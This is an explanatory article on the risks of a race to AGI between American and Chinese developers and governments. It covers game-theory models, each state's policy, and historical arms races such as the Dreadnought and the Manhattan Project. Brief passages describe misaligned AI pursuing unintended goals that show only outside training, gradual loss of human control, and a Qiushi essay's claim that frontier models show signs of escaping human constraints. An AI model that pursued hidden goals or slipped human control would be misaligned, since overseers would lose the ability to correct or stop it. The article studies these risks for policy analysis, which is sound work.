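# Risks of a race to AGI between rival developers and states

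## What is an AGI race, and who is in it?

An AGI race is a competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each side speeds up because it expects the others to. AGI is an AI system able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. The competitors are a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese. The US and Chinese governments are also involved, and can restrict access to chips, write laws and use force. Critics fear that developers in a hurry will take less care with systems they do not fully understand, and that a state that expects to lose may act drastically while it still can. Those who want to race are more afraid of what a rival would do if it won.

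### When does a system count as AGI?

People define AGI in very different ways. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects this and other definitions, and cites press reports that a contract between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that people are not general either, and argues that how fast a system adapts to new tasks is easier to measure than an endless list of abilities.

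Definitions of AGI that sound alike can set very different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how close a model is to AGI. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, chosen on the basis of a century of intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, so people who focus on different abilities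 can agree on the facts and still disagree about how near AGI is.

Experts disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. Her reason, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), is that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that intelligence requires. The label probably matters less to the race than either side suggests, because developers speed up based on what they expect the next system to do.

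Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The superintelligence Genewein and colleagues describe would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

One possible path from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the computing power available to AI by about 1.5 a year and larger investment by 2.5, while better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying it by 3. Together these make a roughly tenfold yearly gain. In an intelligence explosion, that yearly factor would rise instead of staying constant as it does in steady exponential growth, since each gain in AI would also speed up the research behind the next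 one. But experiments would still take time and electricity, new ideas may get harder to find, and nobody knows at what point these limits would outweigh the faster research.

A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen even when the system has no malice and its developers are careful. Developers train modern systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but, as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The difference may show only when the system operates in a setting unlike its training. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats it as a matter of degree and describes a gradual slide as more likely than a sudden break.

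### Three contests under one name

The word "race" covers at least three kinds of rivalry, and they have different prizes.

Talk of arms races became common in the late 1800s, as Britain and rival European powers competed to build the stronger navy, according to *AI and Arms Races*, an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Political scientists use the term more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) adopts the scholar Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, above 10% a year against a usual 4 or 5%, caused by the rivalry itself. American spending on military AI fell far short of this definition, at about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. That figure is old, but most of the money in AI was already private then, and little of that private money went to weapons.

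Companies, meanwhile, compete for customers and capital, and nobody wins that contest permanently. Arbel and Tokson (2026) observe in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the leading laboratories change places in performance rankings almost monthly, and that many users switch to whichever model is cheaper or more convenient.

A race in the everyday sense has a finish line, like the contest to put a person on the Moon. It is disputed whether AGI has one. Arbel and Tokson say it does not, because knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same type. Competitors had learned where to look just by seeing that the approach worked. The one exception Arbel and Tokson take seriously is AI that improves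 itself, and they doubt that too, because chips and electricity would hold it back. If they are wrong, there is a finish line of sorts at the point where a lead starts to widen on its own.

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the others, usually measured in months. It becomes a decisive advantage if it is large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A company can have a large lead in sales without being close to a decisive advantage. A world is unipolar if one actor alone holds the most advanced AI, and multipolar if several hold comparable systems.

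AGI mixes the three contests because the same model can be used in all of them. A company sells it to businesses, offers it to the military and uses it to develop the next model, while investors fund all this partly in the hope of AGI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five American races with China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to bring it into national security. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* adds that for years people spoke of "the AI race" without making clear whether they meant ordinary economic competition or a bid for world domination. The difference matters because a good argument for keeping a strong AI industry has little bearing on whether anyone should try to reach superintelligence first.

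### The developers, and who decides what

As of December 2026, the frontier developers, which train the most capable models, are companies rather than government laboratories. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) lead. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also compete in the United States. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), alongside MiniMax, Baidu and Tencent. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months.

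The strongest systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, often in large groups. Genewein and colleagues list examples of what AI has done, including translating Bun, a software toolkit of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. AI also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

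Companies decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it, while states decide who may buy advanced chips, what stays secret and what the law requires. Only states can use force, for example against a rival's data centres. In the United States, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the Trump administration later allowed some of these exports under conditions. President Trump also cancelled a Biden order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information.

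The division is untidy in practice, since companies lobby governments and governments buy from companies. It also creates a danger, because private developers' timetables can differ from those of their governments, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. A release planned for commercial reasons could therefore alarm a foreign state, even though no official at home meant to send a signal.

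### The security dilemma and two games

Alarm of this sort is central to the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe, so both arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. This can happen even if neither state wants a war, because each cannot tell whether the other's preparations are defensive and assumes the worst. Kreps and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem harder than missiles did, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in code, data and private computing centres. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race can by itself start this cycle of arming, as each side takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

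Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us describe the problem more exactly. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each side, in which no side can do better by changing only its own. In the tables, two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. The first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and larger is better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for finding the equilibria.

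The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, and B faces the same payoffs. The only equilibrium is that both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

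In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p + (1 − p) to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better by holding back when p is above one half. Credible evidence that the rival will hold back can therefore end this race, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

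Which game fits depends largely on what the winner would get. Suppose that in the first table any race, whether one side runs it or both, has a probability q of ending in a loss of control that leaves everyone with zero. Joint restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone is worth 4(1 − q), which drops below 3 once q exceeds one quarter. Against a rival who races, racing is still worth more than holding back, 2(1 − q) against 1 − q. So when q is above one quarter, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. That threshold has no significance beyond the table's invented numbers, but two governments looking at the same technology could well be playing different games because one thinks loss of control is likely and the other does not.

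In reality, there are more than two rivals, and they choose repeatedly, with many options between holding back and racing. They also can't see clearly what the others are doing. Kreps and colleagues describe transparency as a prisoner's dilemma too, because a state that shows what it is doing may fall behind if the other cheats.

### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, and that this prospect could set off a race. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, in which teams can trade safety for speed. For some years public debate focused more on autonomous weapons. Then in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, and a commission that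 advises Congress on China proposed an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in an advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a wider campaign by technology companies. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". By 2026 the race had prominent critics, including Arbel and Tokson in May and Rendall and colleagues in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September, while President Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

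## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

The American government openly says it is racing China for dominance in AI. Neither government has publicly committed to building superintelligence first, and there is little evidence that China is trying to. But China would look much the same whether it had no interest in such a race, was racing quietly, or would race if it had enough chips.

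### What would count as evidence

The Manhattan Project is a rough guide to what a state race to superintelligence would look like. Like that project, the race would probably involve a declared goal, state-directed spending, secrecy, and attempts to keep essential inputs from the rival, as when the US government tried to buy up the world's uranium before anyone else could.

A government may restrict chip sales to keep the chips out of another country's weapons, and it may promise to lead the world in AI because it wants exports, so neither action proves that it is racing to superintelligence. Silence about superintelligence also proves little, since a government would not announce the aim of a secret programme. Even if both countries invest heavily, they are racing only if they are reacting to each other rather than investing for reasons of their own.

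### The United States

The most explicit American proposal is still the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission. It calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which defines AGI as systems that match people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

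The commission proposed working through private companies rather than a government laboratory, so its plan was less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest government priority, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before lower-rated ones. Two years later, private investors still pay for most of the work. The closest the government has come is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. It opens the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to AI, but its stated purpose is faster scientific discovery.

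The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but applied it to a broader goal than superintelligence. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. A country could win that race by selling its chips and models around the world, without building superintelligence.

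In September 2026, Trump tied the speed of American AI development to competition with China. The day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26 he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

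This is racing in the strict sense, because the rival is the reason for not slowing down. It is weaker evidence that Trump is aiming for superintelligence. He compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to "hoaxes", and someone who dismisses that danger may not expect AI to become that powerful.

The two governments' vocabulary no longer helps to settle the question. On September 22 Trump told the United Nations that his government would from then on call AI "super intelligence" (The Express Tribune, *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Within days China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to use the term too (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House website, which carries the November press release *ICYMI* (2026), lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities. A reader who missed the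 renaming could easily take that for a national commitment to build superintelligence, but "SI" now covers AI of every kind.

### Selling chips to a rival

The United States can deny China chips more easily than any other input to AI development. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and China has struggled to make comparable chips in large numbers.

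In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Weeks later the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the limits, and a year later the administration tightened the limits.

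The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. In November 2026 the administration tightened its curbs again.

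Rendall and colleagues take Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. That seems right, at least for a race to superintelligence. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deny customers to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. This argument makes sense if the contest is a commercial one that will last for decades, but much less sense if superintelligence is a few years away and whoever builds it first will dominate the other, because the United States would then be selling its rival the main input needed to build it. Trump has not resolved this contradiction. On December 4, 2026, a year after approving the sales, he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to the Russian news site Life.ru in *Trump Declares US Superiority over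 China in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### China

China's declared national goals for AI are mostly about using it. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The policy's main targets are for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices, which are meant to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models well behind the frontier.

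The official statements of November 2026 put more weight on safety. On November 3 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported this under the headline *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Faster legislation is compatible with fast development, but it would be an odd promise from a government that believed any delay could be fatal.

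The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay suggests that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, though it doesn't set policy. Their concern could lead to restraint if they mainly fear losing control of superintelligence, or to a race if they come to fear American control of it more. Rendall and colleagues, writing a month earlier, thought that policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this made a preventive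 war less likely. The *Qiushi* essay makes it less safe to assume that policymakers will be so complacent.

The Chinese state spends heavily on the foundations of AI. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. This money would help in a race to superintelligence, but China would want its own chip industry even if it had no interest in superintelligence, especially after the United States cut off supplies.

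China shows little of the secrecy one would expect around a crash programme. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all published the weights of leading models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run them. A government that saw these models as the way to dominate the world would probably stop the companies from giving them away. However, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information.

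China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need, but largely in response to American chip controls and tariffs. Its handling of Nvidia's H20 chip is better evidence of whether it is racing. When Washington allowed sales to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. A country racing to superintelligence would take every chip it could get, but Beijing seemed willing to accept slower progress in the short term to become independent of American chips.

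### Did Americans invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and agree with much of it. They think some of those spreading the story believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and gain from lighter regulation and public support. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain overstated a foreign danger, such as the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

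The 2024 proposal fits this account fairly well. The introduction to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's summary lists AI alongside chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries that China wants to dominate. It mentions no Chinese AGI programme, although the Commission's first recommendation is to race for AGI. Still, a claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger on the story's origins than on what Chinese leaders privately intend.

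Those who think China is racing point first to its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only the beginning and superintelligence as the destination. These statements show that Chinese executives, like American ones, have such ambitions for their companies. Showing a race between states would require evidence that Beijing is directing or funding these companies towards superintelligence in particular.

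A second reply is that China would hide such a programme. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how well China could hide it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with even odds that China is racing in secret, and thinks that if China were not racing, there would be a 90% chance of it looking as it does today. If a racing China would have only a 30% chance of looking the same, the analyst should lower the probability of a secret race from 50% to 25% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9)). If that chance were 80%, the probability would fall only to about 47%. People who disagree about China often seem to disagree about how well it could hide a programme.

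China could plausibly hide a small effort to build superintelligence, but an effort large enough to overtake the leading American companies would be much harder to conceal. Large data centres are visible from space and need a great deal of electricity, although a satellite photograph does not show whether a data centre is serving ordinary customers or training a secret model. Researchers can also reveal a secret programme if they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers have not stopped publishing in this way.

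I think many hawks would say the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China lacks the means to race. A country short of advanced chips might sensibly concentrate on applying the models it has, whatever its leaders would prefer. In that case, "AI Plus" reflects China's constraints and is little evidence of what it wants. Beijing might start racing as soon as it had enough chips. American export controls make this harder to judge because they keep us from seeing what China would do without a shortage. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H20 is only weak evidence against this view, since a state planning a longer race would also want to stop depending on its rival.

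### How a false belief can start a real race

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief that there is a race spreads. The assurance game shows how this could happen between two governments that would both rather hold back. In the table given earlier, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 1.

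Suppose that both countries are holding back, and that lobbyists persuade American officials that there is only a 40% chance that China will continue to do so. Holding back now seems worth 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, and racing 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the United States races. China was content to hold back, but now it gets 1 if it holds back and 2 if it races, so it races too. American officials then see the Chinese programme they predicted, and have no way of finding out that it would not exist without theirs.

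The officials mistakenly treated China's choice as fixed. If China will race whenever the United States does, racing is worth only 2. Holding back is still worth 2.2 even at a 40% chance of Chinese restraint, so it was the better choice. Officials who account for China's reaction should hold back whenever that chance is above one third, rather than one half as before.

Governments watch each other and can misread what they see. American officials may intend a chip ban to limit China's military, while Chinese officials see an attempt to keep their country permanently behind. China then puts more money into making chips at home, which American officials see as preparation for a race. Each side can also misread proposals to slow down. Some Chinese commentators read American calls for a slowdown as containment, understandably, since a freeze would favor whichever country was ahead. Trump, by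 contrast, said in September that people who want brakes on AI want "to stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. If both governments think this way, each could mistake even a sincere offer of restraint for a trick.

The argument depends on China preferring mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race whatever the United States said or did, so talk of a race could not cause one, and American restraint would only give China an advantage. Many who want the United States to race believe this is the real situation. China's public behaviour so far gives this view little support but cannot rule it out, because nobody has yet seen what Beijing would do if it had all the chips it wanted.

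## What do past arms races show?

Disputes between states that have been arming against each other have turned into wars about three times as often as other disputes. Most of these disputes still ended without war, and nobody has shown that the arming caused the higher rate of war. Individual cases are often more useful than the averages for thinking about AI, because they show how a leader can lose its lead and which kinds of restraint have held.

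### When arming spirals and when it settles

The best-known model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also did early work on forecasting the weather. Richardson was a Quaker, and he began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He let x and y stand for the arms of two countries and described how fast each changes over time:

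dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term −ax is the slowing effect of the cost of its own arms, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant g stands for grievances, which push a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons; g is negative if the country is content. The second equation has the same parts for the other country.

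If ab is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs fear and arms settle at a steady level. If ab is smaller than kl, arms can grow without limit. Suppose two identical countries start with equal arms, x, and that a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10. Each country's arms then change at a rate of 10 − 0.5x, so they grow while x is below 20, shrink while it is above 20, and settle at 20. If the countries react three times as strongly, so that k = 1.5, the rate becomes 10 + 0.5x, which is always positive and increases as arms grow.

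Even contented countries can end up in a spiral. With k = 1.5 and g = −10, the rate is 0.5x − 10, so two such countries disarm if they start below 20 and arm forever if they start above it. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness of this kind. Extra rivals make a spiral more likely. With a = 1 and k = 0.6, any two countries would settle, but three would not, because each reacts to two others and 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1.

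Whether an arms race settles also depends on what each side reacts to. If countries respond only to the gap between their rival's arms and their own, the race always settles, because the motive to build more shrinks as the weaker side catches up. Richardson thought this could not fully explain arms races, since real ones do escalate without settling.

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, when France and Russia faced Germany and Austria-Hungary. For simplicity, he assumed that the two alliances reacted in the same way, and he counted trade between them as goodwill that cancelled part of the threat. In his data, reproduced in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, the four countries' combined spending grew each year by about 73% of the amount above £195 million.

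| Year | Combined military spending (£ million) | Excess over £195 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

Richardson concluded that goodwill among the four countries would have offset £195 million of military spending, and that the race began because they were spending slightly more than that. Their spending above that level more than doubled every year.

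The fit is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only four yearly changes. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's own generals and arms makers kept pushing budgets up, with no reaction to the rival. Economists who looked for such reactions in longer series of military spending found little stable evidence of them. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

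Some build-ups had mainly domestic causes. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, traces the Soviet nuclear build-up largely to weak political leaders, who had little control over the commission that ran weapons procurement. China kept a small nuclear force for decades, even though the American and Soviet arsenals were far larger.

Richardson did not think a spiral was inevitable. He said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

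### From arming to war

Richardson's equations don't include the decision to go to war, and one critic told him that an arms spiral might just as naturally end in bankruptcy. The equations therefore can't show whether arms races lead to war, and researchers have tried to answer that question by counting how many races ended in one.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the two sides' estimated rates of growth in military spending beforehand, so a high score meant both had been arming quickly. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them (82%) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

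Other researchers soon found reasons to doubt Wallace's result. He had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so a handful of events supplied most of his evidence. His index could also produce a high score when one country's spending rose very steeply while its rival was hardly arming, and nobody managed to reproduce it. When the political scientist Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with changes to the method, only 25% of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. That was somewhat more than among the other disputes, but the difference was small enough to be chance. About 77% of the wars in his data had no mutual build-up before them.

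Susan Sample then tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link in every combination, and excluding the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one of her tests, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes (8%). Newer data on some 2,300 confrontations between rival states show a similar gap, 21% against 8%, although those figures rely on a provisional measure of build-ups.

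There is still evidence of a link between arms races and war, but the link is much weaker than Wallace thought. In Sample's test, nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

It is harder to show that arming causes war. States arm because they expect to fight, so the prospect of war can cause the build-up. A long quarrel over territory can also cause both the build-up and the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. All these studies also started from disputes, so they missed any dispute that an arms race prevented, along with the effect of any that it provoked.

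Sample (1998) argued in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* that most leaders believe in power politics, and that this belief changes how they see and handle a dispute when both sides are arming. This is a plausible way for arming to do harm, but rivals with nuclear weapons have a strong reason to stop short of war whatever their leaders believe, and some of Sample's later work suggests that the link between arming and war may be weaker in the nuclear age.

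The best recent evidence suggests that increases in military spending are, if anything, followed by less conflict. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. This is informative because countries often spend more when they expect trouble, which should have made spending look more dangerous than it is. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, or about half a percentage point, since countries in the data were in conflict 26% of the time.

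Most of that fall was in civil wars. In autocracies the risk rose slightly. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of states, but they did find a fall when they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. They measured spending rather than races, so their results do not contradict Sample's. But the results make it harder to argue that arming usually provokes an attack.

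The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the most often cited example, but even its connection with war is indirect. Dirk Bönker's article *The Making of a Naval Race*, in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, concludes that the race, which Britain had clearly won years earlier, did not cause the decision for war. But the race left the two countries hostile and distrustful, and losing it added to German leaders' panic about their country's future as a world power. Bönker considers that panic necessary for the risks they took in July 1914. This fits the theory of preventive war, in which states fight because they expect to grow weaker.

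### The Dreadnought and the leader's problem

In the early 1900s Britain had by far the world's strongest navy. Its naval chief, Sir John Fisher, learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning battleships that carried only big guns, and decided to build one first. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, little more than a year after work on it began. It had ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on a typical battleship, and its turbine engines could sustain almost 21 knots without the breakdowns older engines suffered at high speed.

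According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Battleship Design*, HMS Dreadnought made all other battleships obsolete. Most of the best ones were British. Britain went from a lead of 25 first-class battleships to a lead of one ship of the new type, according to The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete*. This gave Germany a chance to compete on nearly equal terms. In 1906 it decided to build three large ships of the new kinds a year, and in 1908 it raised that to four.

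Fisher's critics said that he had thrown away Britain's advantage, and some historians agree. The criticism is fair only if other navies would have waited. The United States began building its first two ships of the type in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910. If Fisher had held back, another navy's ships would probably have made Britain's old fleet obsolete a few years later anyway. By moving first, Britain gained a head start of about three years over the Americans.

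Britain lost its lead in ships but kept its advantage in shipyards and its ability to raise money, and these decided the race. In 1909, amid fears that Germany was building faster than it admitted, the British government ordered many new warships and raised taxes to help pay for them. Germany could not keep up. When war came in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster type with lighter armour) to Germany's 17. Something similar could happen in AI. A new training method can quickly make existing models obsolete, but a developer with more chips and electricity is still better placed to exploit it.

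The public made the naval race between Britain and Germany hard to stop. Newspapers, political parties and navy leagues treated the fleet as a measure of national worth, and industries in both countries depended on naval orders. Bönker notes that clear-headed observers in both countries foresaw the result almost as soon as the race began, but German navy leaders would not accept it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had designed the German programme, blocked every compromise that successive chancellors tried to reach with Britain.

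### Racing against an imagined rival

The United States built the atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

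The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because the reason for the work no longer applied. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

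By the time Germany dropped out of the race, the Manhattan Project had reasons besides momentum to continue. The United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders expected an invasion to cost many lives. They had also spent close to $2 billion and wanted something to show for it. Some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat published this memory about forty years later. Proof that China is not racing to superintelligence might therefore change US behavior less than one would hope.

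In the case of the missile gap, the United States had a real rival but badly overestimated its strength. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

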